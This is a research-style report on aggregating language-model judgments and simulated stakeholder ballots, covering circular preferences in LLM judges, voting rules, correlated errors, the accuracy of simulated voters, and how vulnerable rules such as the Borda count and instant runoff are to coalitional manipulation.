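A single model's judgments can be circular when it weighs several criteria. Suppose it compares transport plans on cost, speed and fairness, and prefers whichever plan is better on at least two of the three. If the plans rank ABC on cost, BCA on speed and CAB on fairness, the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Three voters with those rankings would produce the same majority cycle.

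Position bias can have the same effect. A judge that always picks the first text will produce a circle if the prompts put A before B, B before C and C before A. Random variation can also produce a circle, especially when the plans are close in quality.

Asking for a full ranking hides these contradictions. A model that would give circular answers about pairs has to break the circle somewhere to produce a ranked list, and the list does not show where. A consistent list on its own is no evidence that the model's underlying preferences are consistent. One prompt in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tells the model to write down a verdict on every pair of answers before the final list, so a reader can compare the two.

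### Counting circular triads

In 1940, the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed measuring a judge's consistency by counting circular triads, which are sets of three options whose pairwise verdicts form a circle. The count requires only the number of wins for each option. In a triple without a circle, exactly one option beats both of the others. An option with w wins does this in w(w − 1)/2 triples, so with k options

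circular triads = k(k − 1)(k − 2)/6 − the sum of w(w − 1)/2 over all options.

Suppose a simulated stakeholder compares five plans in pairs, and the plans win 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons. A triple of plans is consistent if one plan beats the other two. The plan with four wins does this in six triples, and the plans with two wins do it in one each, so eight of the ten triples are consistent and two are circular. The top plan beat every other plan, so the circular triples involve only the lower four and the stakeholder's favourite is still clear.

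An even quicker test is to compare the plans' win counts. If the judge never declares a tie, its answers contain a circle exactly when at least two plans have the same number of wins. Systems that add up pairwise wins, such as that of Liu and colleagues, already have these counts.

*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistency before relying on a model's ranking. The coefficient equals 1 minus the number of circular triads divided by the largest number possible among k items, which is k(k² − 1)/24 for odd k and k(k² − 4)/24 for even k. The five-plan example has a coefficient of 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. With 32 drafts, at most 1,360 of the 4,960 triples can be circular, or 27%. A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would make about 25% of the triples circular, so a coefficient near zero means the answers are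 hardly more consistent than coin tosses.

A high coefficient does not show that the judge is right, or even that it would give the same answers again. A judge that put the plans in a random order before each run and answered every question according to that order would never produce a circular judgment.

### Measured rates

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested two OpenAI models as judges on AlpacaEval, a collection of varied instructions with answers from many language models. For each of four sets of three models, the judge compared the three answers to each instruction in pairs, twice in each order. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, circular judgments were most common when the three models were of similar quality. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, they occurred at close to the rate expected from coin tosses, whichever models it compared.

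Wang and colleagues used MT-Bench, which has six answers to each prompt. They combined the two presentation orders in two ways. The first method takes the judge's verdict in each order and records a tie if the verdicts conflict. The second averages the probabilities that the judge assigns to each verdict and picks the likelier winner.

Pokharel and colleagues had three open models with seven or eight billion parameters compare pairs of households seeking homeless services in St. Louis and pairs of patients arriving at an emergency department. The models' consistency coefficients ranged from 0.79 to 0.93, which means that about 2% to 5% of triples were circular.

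| Study | Judge | Circular or inconsistent triples |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o, separate verdicts | 2.2–2.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o, averaged probabilities | 0.3–0.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, separate verdicts | 21.8–23.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, averaged probabilities | 2.3–4.0% |
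| Pokharel and colleagues | Three models with 7–8 billion parameters | about 2–5% |

Differences in results between studies are weak evidence about the judges, because the studies use different materials and definitions. Wang and colleagues also count a triple as inconsistent if A beats B and B ties with C, but A does not beat C. Averaging the probabilities removes most ties, which probably explains part of the large drop for Llama.

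Even a low rate of circular triads produces many of them when there are many drafts. At 2.2%, a stakeholder's answers about 32 drafts would contain about 110. These matter for choosing a plan if they involve the leading drafts, which is more likely when those drafts are similar in quality.

Position bias explains only some of the circular judgments. In the AlpacaEval experiment, GPT-4-Turbo still gave circular judgments on some instructions where its verdicts did not depend on the order of the texts. Running each pair in both orders reduced its circular judgments by 17% to 44% compared with choosing one order at random. This did not help with GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose verdicts depended on order for over 96% of instructions.

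Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a much higher figure in *ELSPR*, 67.96% for Qwen2.5-Max, a large model from Alibaba. This is the share of answers that belong to a cyclic group. They count verdicts that change with presentation order as ties. One contradiction can put every answer in such a group. For example, if a judge ranks seven answers consistently except that it prefers the last to the first, only five of the 35 triples are circular (14%), but all seven answers belong to the cyclic group.

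In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) report that eight small open models made circular judgments at an average rate of 44% when comparing how engaging dialogue responses were. With six responses per dialogue, at most eight of the 20 triples (40%) can be circular if every pair has a single winner. The reported rate is higher, so the calculation probably also counted verdicts that flipped with the order of the texts.

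### Whether circular answers can be reduced

In each study that compared judges of clearly different strength, the stronger models made fewer circular judgments. GPT-4-Turbo made fewer than GPT-3.5-Turbo, and GPT-4o made fewer than Llama-3.1-8B. This suggests that the leading models of late 2026 would make fewer still, but none of these five studies tested them. The improvement may not continue, because newer models often reason at length by default, and both Xu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues found that asking a judge to reason before its verdict made circular answers more common.

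Giving GPT-4-Turbo a checklist of criteria in the prompt slightly reduced circular judgments, but letting it declare ties increased them. Yu and colleagues also found more inconsistency when their prompt allowed ties.

Training can reduce cycles further. Yu and colleagues collected Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts, removed those that conflicted with a consistent order, and trained a smaller Qwen model on the roughly 80% that remained. After this training, 50.5% of answers were in cyclic groups, compared with 64.3% after training on all the verdicts. Removing a random 20% instead had little effect. But agreement with human judges rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%, so most of the gain in consistency did not improve accuracy.

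Scoring each text separately with a single number and sorting the numbers prevents circles but can produce ties. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences, GPT-4o's most likely score on a nine-point scale was the same for both answers in 17% of cases. Wang and colleagues resolved most of these ties by averaging all nine scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. This average favoured the better answer in 72% of the tied cases. An operator who can obtain the probabilities can therefore reduce ties without bringing circles back.

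An operator can estimate the share of circular triples with fewer comparisons by testing a random sample of drafts. Thirty drafts need 435 comparisons, whereas 200 need 19,900. The estimate is sound because every triple is equally likely to enter the sample, so a judge's expected share is the same at any sample size. Pokharel and colleagues found that the share stayed about the same as they sampled more cases, and took this as evidence about how the models make errors, but random sampling would produce this result whatever the cause of the errors.

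Operators should check consistency within a run alongside stability between runs, because the better model on one measure can be the worse one on the other. On the family housing data, Llama had a higher coefficient of consistency than Qwen, 0.87 against 0.79. But Qwen's rankings were more similar between two runs, with a correlation of 0.93 against 0.88 for Llama.

### What each rule does with circular answers

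The Borda count can still be computed, because it adds up wins whether or not they form a ranking. It also remains monotonic, because changing a verdict in the winner's favour gives the winner a point and takes one from a rival. If a stakeholder's answers about A, B and C form a circle, each option gets one point from those comparisons, so these answers don't affect the order of the three.

For a single judge, the Borda winner is the option with the most wins. It can still lose a direct comparison to some rival X, but then it must beat another option that beats X. Otherwise X would beat the winner and everything the winner beats, and so have more wins. The judge's own answers therefore always contain an indirect argument for the winner.

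Circular answers from one stakeholder can affect pairwise majority voting more than Borda count. Suppose one stakeholder ranks the plans ABC, another ranks them CBA, and a third prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The two rankings cancel out, so the circular answers decide every pair and produce a majority cycle. Under Borda count, the plans tie at 3 points each. An operator who finds a majority cycle after pairwise prompting should therefore check each stakeholder's win counts before attributing the cycle to disagreement between stakeholders.

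Allowing circular answers does not get around Arrow's theorem either, because the rule must still handle profiles in which every stakeholder's answers form a ranking.

Comparing every draft with one fixed reference draft would save many model calls, but circular judgments make the result depend on the reference. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 language models by their win rates against a fixed opponent, using each of the 20 in turn as the opponent. On average, two such rankings gave only 61% of the models the same place. Comparing every model with every other produced a ranking closer to one based on human votes. The method of combining the full set of comparisons may matter less. In simulations with 50 options and a known true order, Pokharel and colleagues found that win counts, a Bradley–Terry model and a third method were almost equally accurate.

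Another approach gives less weight to inconsistent judges. Qian and colleagues estimate each judge's reliability from the comparisons alone, and their estimates closely track how rarely the judge gives circular answers. On a set of news summaries, weighting judges this way raised the jury's correlation with human scores from 49.4% to 50.5%. The method suits judges who are all assessing the same quality. On a panel of stakeholders, it could give a group less weight merely because the model simulates that group less consistently.

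A rule can also return a set of options instead of a winner. The top cycle is the smallest set whose members all beat everything outside it. If A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D, the top cycle is A, B and C. This avoids an arbitrary choice among them but leaves the decision to someone else. The top cycle can also fail to narrow the options. In the seven-answer example, one contradictory verdict puts every answer in the set.

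### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one, and when there is a cycle, it assigns probabilities to the options. These probabilities are the best mixed strategy in a two-player game in which each player names an option and wins or loses by the majority margin between the two options. A computer can find them quickly, even with many options.

When three options form a cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. In Conitzer and colleagues' example with 23 ballots, A beats B by one vote, B beats C by three, and C beats A by seven.

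| Option | Margin between the other two | Probability | Borda total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3/11 (27%) | 20 |
| B | 7 | 7/11 (64%) | 24 |
| C | 1 | 1/11 (9%) | 25 |

C wins the Borda count but has the lowest probability in the lottery. Its large victory over A matters little because the lottery rarely selects A and usually selects B, which beats C.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose maximal lotteries as a target for training language models. When preferences form a symmetrical cycle, such as ABC, BCA and CAB, the Borda scores are equal, but random variation in training may give one option a slightly higher reward. Further training would push the model towards that option, although the preferences give no reason to favour it. A maximal lottery would give each option a probability of one third. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning from human feedback, an existing method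 that trains a model to do well in direct comparisons with alternatives, approximates such a lottery. They also cite a proof that maximal lotteries are the only voting rule involving chance that meets a probabilistic version of Arrow's main conditions.

A lottery suits a model that answers the same question many times, since different users can receive different answers. It is harder to defend when a group needs one transport plan, because the lottery may select an option that had only a 9% chance of being drawn.

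## Experiments on what a model's ballot measures

A ranking without circular judgments can still be wrong, but what counts as wrong depends on how the operator interprets the ranking. If a model playing a shopkeeper ranks a bus lane last, the operator could treat this as a preference in its own right, as a prediction of how a real shopkeeper would vote, or as an estimate of how good the bus lane is.

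If a model's ballot expresses a preference, the theorems of Arrow and Gibbard apply. There is no outside standard to check the ballot against, so an experiment can only test whether the ranking stays the same when the prompt changes in irrelevant ways. A ballot that predicts how shopkeepers would vote is easier to test, because the operator can ask them. If the ballot is an estimate about the plans themselves, it can be right or wrong, so voting is a way to pool evidence and the relevant theory is statistical.

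The ballots in the simulated Chicago referendum are predictions of how each community's real residents would vote. The ballots in the system by Liu and colleagues are closer to estimates, because a question such as which presentation would get a phone more coverage has a correct answer, even if nobody ever learns it.

### Voting as a way of estimating the best option

Condorcet treated votes as noisy estimates of a truth. In his model, every voter has the same fixed probability of ranking any pair of options correctly. Given a noise model, we can calculate for each option how probable the observed ballots would be if that option were the best. The option that makes the ballots most probable is the maximum-likelihood winner. Conitzer (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, asks which common rules always elect this winner under some noise model.

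*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) proves that the Borda count gives the maximum likelihood estimate of the best option under one model of how voters rank options. With k options, the model assumes that the chance of a voter putting the best one in place i is proportional to 2^(k − i). With three options, the best one comes first with probability 4/7, second with 2/7 and last with 1/7. Multiplying these chances over all the ballots adds the exponents, which gives the option's Borda score. On the five ballots used earlier, three ABC and two BCA, the results are proportional to 2⁶ = 64 for A, 2⁷ = 128 for B and 2² = 4 for C. The ballots are therefore twice as probable if B is the best option as if A is.

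According to *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (2012), Young found that under Condorcet's noise model, the Borda winner is the option most likely to be best when the noise is high enough. The most likely complete ranking is always the Kemeny ranking, the one that agrees with the most pairwise comparisons on the ballots. On the five ballots, B is most likely to be the best option if voters get each pair right less than about 59% of the time. Above that accuracy, A is. An operator who wants the best estimate therefore needs to know how accurate the ballots are, and has reason to use the Borda count if the judges are weak and to follow the majority if they are accurate.

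Instant runoff cannot be justified as a maximum-likelihood rule for picking a winner. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) cites a proof that any such rule must satisfy consistency, which means that if two panels each elect A, the merged panel must elect A too. Instant runoff violates this condition.

All these results assume that voters' mistakes are independent given the truth. Conitzer shows that without this assumption, every voting rule is the maximum-likelihood rule for some noise model, so the theory gives no reason to prefer one rule to another.

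### Errors that stakeholders share

Condorcet's jury theorem depends on the same assumption. Suppose an odd number M of voters choose between two answers, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is then right with probability

Σ C(M, j) pʲ (1 − p)^(M − j), summed over every j greater than M/2,

where C(M, j) is the number of ways to choose j voters out of M. If p is above one half, this approaches 1 as M grows. With p = 0.6, it is 68% for five voters and about 96% for 77, the number of communities in the Chicago simulation.

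Shared errors put a limit on this improvement. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes among N voters as

p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N,

where ρ is the average correlation between one voter being right and another being right. By this measure, N correlated voters are worth N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, which is never more than 1/ρ. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 for repeated answers from one model. Even at 0.53, 77 voters would be worth fewer than two independent ones. Adding more samples brings the group's answer closer to the model's most common answer, whether or not that answer is right.

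Using several models helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine model judges contained only about 2.2 independent votes, and finds that it did not meaningfully outperform its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. Weighting the judges does not remove an error that most of them share. Qian and colleagues point out that their method for finding reliable judges may leave a bias towards longer texts in place if most judges consistently show it.

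Combining votes from voters that run on the same model can still improve accuracy if the voters see different information. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three classifiers that use the same model to identify speakers in council meetings but give it different examples or context. Between 24% and 30% of each classifier's errors were ones the other two did not make, and a majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any of the three alone.

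Simulated stakeholders also get different inputs, but a description of a shopkeeper mostly adds information about shopkeepers' interests and little about whether a bus lane would shorten journeys. If the model overestimates that effect, it may do so on every ballot, and adding stakeholders won't correct the error. Where stakeholders disagree because their interests conflict, no single answer is correct, so the jury theorem does not apply. Adding stakeholders is then useful for representing more interests.

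Letting stakeholders read each other's answers adds another source of dependence. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction between models can magnify their biases or overturn their individual preferences, and that the effect changes nonlinearly with group size. Collecting ballots separately avoids this but does not make them independent. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), AI agents' first answers, given before any interaction, were far more alike than people's.

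### How stable the ballots are

*LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of stability. It used data from an experiment in which 180 students divided a budget of 60,000 Swiss francs among 24 projects in Zurich. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, an open model from Meta, each simulated 180 voters facing the same choice. Some simulated voters had a description based on a student's survey answers, such as a home district and a preference for transport projects.

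They compared group rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. To compare individual ballots, they divided the number of projects on both lists by the number on at least one. Two random choices of five projects out of 24 would score about 0.13 on average.

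| Measure | Students | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between ballot formats (τ) | 0.81 | 0.71 | about 0.45 |
| Overlap with a student's choices, no description | – | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Overlap with a student's choices, with description | – | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Match with students' group ranking (τ), no description | – | 0.39 | −0.04 |
| Match with students' group ranking (τ), with description | – | 0.54 | 0.12 |

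In the four ballot formats, voters approved any number of projects, approved exactly five, divided ten points among projects, or ranked their top five. The researchers counted the rankings with Borda points. Ranking gave the most consistent results for the students but the least consistent for Llama 2. The researchers suggest that dividing points may suit language models better than ranking, which would be a problem for systems that rely on ranked ballots.

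Reversing the project list changed Llama 2's group ranking so much that τ fell to −0.2. GPT-4 Turbo was less affected by a reversed list, but reversing the projects' identification numbers moved some of its lowest-ranked projects up. Neither model simply favoured the top of the list, so an operator could not correct the effect by subtracting a fixed bonus for early places. The written reasons looked convincing whichever order the list was in, and the problem became visible only when the researchers added up the votes.

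Descriptions made the ballots more accurate but also more stereotyped. GPT-4 Turbo's simulated voters supported projects in their own district and favourite category more often than the students did. Raising the temperature, which controls randomness, from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the average difference between two GPT-4 ballots from 0.44 to 0.67. The match with the students' group ranking slipped from 0.39 to 0.37, so a more varied panel is not necessarily more representative.

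The choices of somewhat later models still depended on the ballot format. In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) simulated more than 50,000 voters using data from three US presidential elections and a 2023 vote on city projects in Aarau, Switzerland. In the Aarau vote, people's choices agreed across formats 97.1% of the time, compared with between 71% and 76% for GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B. Llama 3 was the most consistent of the four models because it kept choosing from a small set of projects, so its consistency is not evidence of accuracy.

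In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to predict how real survey respondents had voted in US presidential elections. It gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of respondents, compared with 84% to 90% for Llama 3.1 8B. These questions had only two possible answers. A ranking of 32 drafts can vary in many more ways, so this result does not show how stable such a ranking would be.

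None of these experiments removed an option and asked the model to rank the rest again, so the size of menu effects on simulated stakeholders' ballots is still unknown.

### Accuracy for one person and for the group

A model can predict individuals' votes badly and still get the group result right, because its errors may cancel out. Suppose 100 people are evenly split between two plans and a model gets 15 of them wrong. If eight errors favour one plan and seven favour the other, the predicted total for each plan is off by one vote. If all 15 favour the same plan, each total is off by 15.

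Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, measured both kinds of accuracy. They used data from 267 people who had compared pairs of proposals from the two main candidates' programmes in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. They trained six models on data from half of the participants and had them predict the other half's choices from details such as age, education and political views. The best model, Llama 2 7B, predicted 76.7% of choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The models usually beat a rule that assumed people always prefer their own side's proposals. They could also predict choices between two proposals from the same candidate, which that rule cannot do.

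To measure the group result, the researchers calculated each proposal's win rate, a version of the Borda score for incomplete data. Win rates from a random 5% of participants, about 13 people, explained roughly 30% of the variation in the win rates for all 267. Adding predicted choices for about 50 others, from a model trained on those 13 people, raised this to around 75%. With a 25% sample, adding predictions gained only 7 to 10 percentage points. This is good evidence that simulated ballots can extend a small survey. But explaining most of the variation doesn't guarantee that the same proposal comes first, which is what matters to an operator choosing one plan.

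At a temperature of zero, the untrained models always chose whichever proposal came first in the prompt. Even after training, some models gave the same answer less than 70% of the time when the two proposals were swapped.

In Qi and colleagues' study, errors did not cancel among men or among women, even when the overall vote share was close. For the 2020 election, Claude predicted 84.8% of individual votes correctly and Llama 85.8%, and their overall vote shares were off by only 3.1 and 1.4 points. But in all three elections studied, Claude's Democratic share was 8.5 to 10.6 points too low among men and 3.3 to 8.6 points too high among women, which made its gap between men and women about three times the real one. Running the model five times and taking the majority did not help, because it made the same mistakes each time.

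Short descriptions made the stereotyping worse. When a prompt stated only the voter's gender, Claude gave the same answer in all 20 repetitions for each gender, which produced a gap between the genders 18 times the real one. If a system describes each stakeholder in only a line or two, its simulated commuters and shopkeepers may disagree much more than real ones do.

Changing the voter's description worked better than asking for fairness. Leaving out gender reduced Claude's largest error for a gender group by 42%, and leaving out education reduced its largest error for an education group by 64%. Leaving out race, however, raised the average error across racial groups by 42%. Overall accuracy barely changed each time, so an operator who checked only overall accuracy would have missed these changes in group error. An instruction not to under-represent the preferences of the voter's racial or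 ethnic community raised Claude's error for Native American voters in 2020 from 12.4 to 25.8 points, although the survey included only 89 of them.

Another approach is to judge a simulated stakeholder by its effect on the decision. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, propose that a representative is good enough if replacing the person with it leaves everyone's expected satisfaction with the outcome unchanged. Differences in wording that have no effect on the outcome don't count against it.

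They tested this on data from the Habermas Machine study. They trained models to write the participants' critiques, replaced either one participant's critique or everyone's, and had the system revise its draft statement again. Predicted satisfaction with the final statement fell little or not at all with trained models, but significantly with untrained ones. Another model produced the satisfaction scores, so the result needs checking with real people. It also may not carry over to ballots, since the experiment tested critiques, which influence a text.

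This standard can also hide poor representation. In a separate test, a model compared the revised statements with the originals. When the researchers replaced only one critique, the choice of model to write the replacement made little difference. They attribute this to the drafting model's tendency to ignore unusual critiques. A poor representative of someone with unusual views could therefore meet the standard because the drafting model would have ignored that person's own critique too. An operator should check individual ballots as well as outcomes, especially for minorities.

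Some simulated stakeholders represent organisations, which have no single ballot to compare with the simulated one. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) builds digital twins of Swiss parties from simulated lawmakers, each based on one lawmaker's parliamentary record. Gudiño-Rosero tests whether statements from the simulated lawmakers' deliberations cover more of the views within a party than its official communications do. A twin could do well on this test and still predict the party's votes badly.

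### How voting rules cope with faulty ballots

Majumdar and colleagues compared individual and group accuracy under several rules. In the real Aarau vote, simulated ballots matched people's pairwise preferences only 5.7% of the time, compared with 84.5% in the US elections, which had two candidates. Group results were much closer, with an average match of 69.9% under two proportional rules. The match was much lower under a rule that funds the most popular projects until the money runs out.

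Equal shares, one of the proportional rules, divides the budget equally among voters and funds a project if its supporters can pay for it from their shares. Cheap projects need few supporters, so they tend to win even when many ballots change. When the researchers removed 80% of the real voters, 84% of the winning projects stayed the same. Equal shares also picks more winners, and its advantage was smaller when the researchers compared equal numbers of winners. The study shows that the choice of rule can matter when ballots are inaccurate, but it did not test the Borda count. A system that needs a single plan also cannot gain stability by funding many cheap projects.

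Converting scores to ranks limits the effect of a single inflated score. In *Sélection de résumés par aspect pour le déploiement industriel*, Hatoum, Combes and colleagues (2026) had a model write sets of summaries and used three automatic quality measures as the voters. They then added a large error to one or two scores for some summaries. With errors in 30% of the summaries, the Borda ranking had a rank correlation (τ) of 0.630 with the original ranking, compared with 0.538 for averaged scores. With errors in 60%, both correlations fell to 0.503.

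The Borda count has an advantage because an error on one measure, however large, can lift a summary no higher than first place on that measure, whereas it can shift an average by any amount. A system that collects rankings from the start already has this protection. The experiment does not show that the Borda count resists errors in the order itself, which are more likely in a simulated stakeholder's ballot.

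*An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024) compared voting rules on multiple-choice questions with known answers. Ten copies of one model ranked the possible answers to each question, and a rule combined their ballots. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models on three standard tests.

| Model and test | One ballot at random | Plurality | Borda count | Instant runoff |
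|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, MMLU | 75.6 | 82.5 | 81.9 | 81.9 |
| Qwen 1.5 110B, MMLU | 72.8 | 72.9 | 72.7 | 72.9 |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU-Pro | 25.9 | 26.5 | 28.5 | 26.5 |
| GLM-4 9B, MMLU-Pro | 31.9 | 36.4 | 34.8 | 36.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, ARC-Challenge | 66.2 | 71.3 | 70.0 | 71.6 |

Voting helped some models a lot and others hardly at all, but the choice between these rules made little difference. Across eight models and three tests, the Borda count and instant runoff were never more than two points apart. Most rules improved on a single ballot with only three voters, while the Borda count needed a few more to reach its full accuracy. The Borda count was among the best rules at keeping wrong answers out of the top places, which would be useful for drawing up a shortlist.

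These results apply most directly to votes on questions with one correct answer. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that many group decisions have no correct answer, and suggest building a test of how well a result represents the voters' preferences. The model copies that voted in their experiments differed only in a number at the start of the prompt, so they had no conflicting interests to represent.

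The researchers also replaced some of the ten voters with voters that ranked the answers at random. Most rules kept their accuracy until about four of the ten were random, and plurality held up especially well. Random ballots are easy to tolerate, though, because they tend to cancel out. Suppose a question has four possible answers, and six ballots put the right one first and the same wrong one second. The right answer leads by 18 Borda points to 12. Four random ballots add an average of six points to each, so the lead stays at six. But if the other four ballots instead share a mistake, ranking that wrong answer first and the right one last, the wrong answer wins by 24 points to 18. Plurality and instant runoff would still elect the right answer, because it has six of the ten first places.

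## How often voting rules can be manipulated and whether models do it

Several voters can change the winner by agreeing on a lie, just as a mistake shared by several ballots can. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows only that a rule such as the Borda count has some profile in which a voter can get a better result by lying. The theorem holds whether such profiles are one in a thousand or one in two, so researchers have measured how common they are.

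Most measurements concern manipulation by coalitions. A profile is open to coalitional manipulation if some group of voters could change their ballots and get a winner that every member of the group prefers. Nokia gives an example in an article on voting by software agents, in which 45 voters rank three options ABC, 40 rank them BCA and 15 rank them CAB. Instant runoff eliminates C and elects A. If 13 of the BCA voters put C first, instant runoff eliminates B instead and C beats A by 55 to 45, so the 13 get their second choice instead of their last.

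The Borda count can also be manipulated on the same ballots, though by a different group. It elects B with 125 points to A's 105 and C's 70. If 21 of the ABC voters report ACB, A wins with 105 points to B's 104.

### How often a coalition could gain

Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, tested voting rules on rankings built from Netflix users' film ratings. Each of the 11,215 profiles has 3 to 11 films and at least 1,000 voters. Under instant runoff, a coalition could manipulate the result in fewer than 12% of profiles, whatever the number of films. The Borda count was more vulnerable than instant runoff, the Schulze method and elimination by Borda score, and its vulnerability increased with the number of films. Manipulation was possible less often in a second dataset, drawn from political elections, but the rules ranked in much the same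 order.

Nokia's article reports averages from an earlier analysis of the film data. Coalitions could gain by manipulating the vote in under 5% of elections with instant runoff and its close variants, in over 40% with a two-round runoff, and in over 80% with plurality.

Durand explains the order of the rules with a simple model in which some voters share one ranking and everyone else's ranking is random. In a large electorate, each rule has a threshold for the share of voters with the common ranking. A coalition can almost always gain below that threshold and almost never above it. The table applies Durand's formulas to different numbers of options.

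| Rule | 3 options | 5 options | 11 options | 32 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Schulze method | 14% | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Elimination by Borda score | 14% | 20% | 23% | 24% |
| Plurality | 14% | 23% | 29% | 32% |
| Borda count | 25% | 50% | 75% | 91% |

The Borda figures follow from a short calculation. Let t be the share of voters with the common ranking, which puts A first and B second. Each of these voters gives A a lead of one point over B, however many options there are. The other voters split evenly between A and B. Those who prefer A give it an average lead of (k + 1)/3 points, the average distance between two random places among k options. Those who prefer B can put B first and A last, for a lead of k − 1. A therefore stays ahead only if

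t + (1 − t)(k + 1)/6 > (1 − t)(k − 1)/2,

which simplifies to t > (k − 2)/(k + 1). With 32 options, a voter who prefers B can raise B's lead on their ballot from an average of 11 points to 31 by lying.

Instant runoff is much harder for these voters to manipulate. In Durand's model, the leading option, A, has an above-average share of first places in every set of remaining options. Voters who prefer B to A never rank A first while B remains, so they have no first places to take away from A. A therefore keeps its above-average share however they vote, and cannot come last in a round.

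If a language model falls back on a default ranking when it writes the stakeholders' ballots, those ballots could resemble Durand's model. Suppose it does so for half of a large panel and ranks at random for the rest. Instant runoff, the Schulze method and elimination by Borda score would then almost always be safe from manipulation by coalitions, but the Borda count would be safe only with four or fewer options. For the Borda count to be safe with 32 drafts, more than 91% of the stakeholders would have to share the default ranking.

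Even instant runoff offers limited protection against manipulation if voters have nothing in common. *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* (de Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau, 2026) calculates how often a coalition could gain when a very large electorate votes completely at random, which researchers widely regard as a worst case.

| Options | Instant runoff | Borda count |
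|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.9% | 100% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 100% |
| 5 | 49.9% | 100% |
| 10 | 88.0% | 100% |
| 14 | 96.2% | 100% |

The Borda figures come from a 1996 proof by Ki Hang Kim and Fred Roush. The rate for instant runoff also approaches 100% as the number of options grows, so its advantage would nearly disappear with 32 drafts and random ballots. Its much better results on film ratings depend on viewers sharing some tastes.

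Other simulations rank the rules similarly. *Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2013) compared eight rules on elections generated in three ways. Instant runoff was the least vulnerable to strategic voting, and the Borda count was among the four most vulnerable.

These rates understate what an operator could do. The members of a coalition must all prefer the new winner and must coordinate, but an operator who rewrites stakeholder descriptions can change any ballot, including one from a stakeholder who ends up worse off.

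### How much one lie is worth

The Borda count does better than instant runoff on the measure Berker and colleagues use, the number of extra truthful ballots needed to match a voter's best lie. If each of the 77 communities in the Chicago simulation had ranked all 27 policies, 25 extra truthful ballots would have been enough to match any lie under the Borda count, while plurality could have required 38 and instant runoff 76.

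Berker and colleagues also prove that, among rules that treat all voters equally and let every option win in some profile, none can improve on the Borda count's figure of k − 2 for k options at every size of electorate. Rules that always elect the Condorcet winner, including the Schulze method, do worse in large electorates because matching a lie among n voters can take at least (n − 1)/2 truthful ballots.

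The measures disagree because a false ranking under the Borda count is useful in many profiles but can change the gap between two options only by a limited amount. A coalition can add up many such changes. Under instant runoff, most false rankings change nothing, but one that changes which option is eliminated first can redirect a large block of votes. The Borda count therefore looks better against one dishonest participant in a panel with many more members than options, while instant runoff looks better against a coordinated group.

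### Whether voters can find a useful lie

An opportunity to manipulate matters only if someone can find it. In *When and How Do Voters Try to Manipulate?*, Kube and Puppe (2009) studied how people try to manipulate Borda elections in the laboratory. Berker and colleagues cite the study as evidence that lying is dangerous without knowing how others will vote.

Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, tested how well neural networks can manipulate elections under the same uncertainty. They trained more than 100,000 small networks, in 26 sizes, on eight voting rules. Each network played one voter in an election with 5 to 21 voters and three to six options. It received that voter's valuation of each option and one of six kinds of partial information about the election, such as how many voters ranked each option first or which option won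 each head-to-head contest. It then chose a ballot from all possible rankings of the options (720 when there are six).

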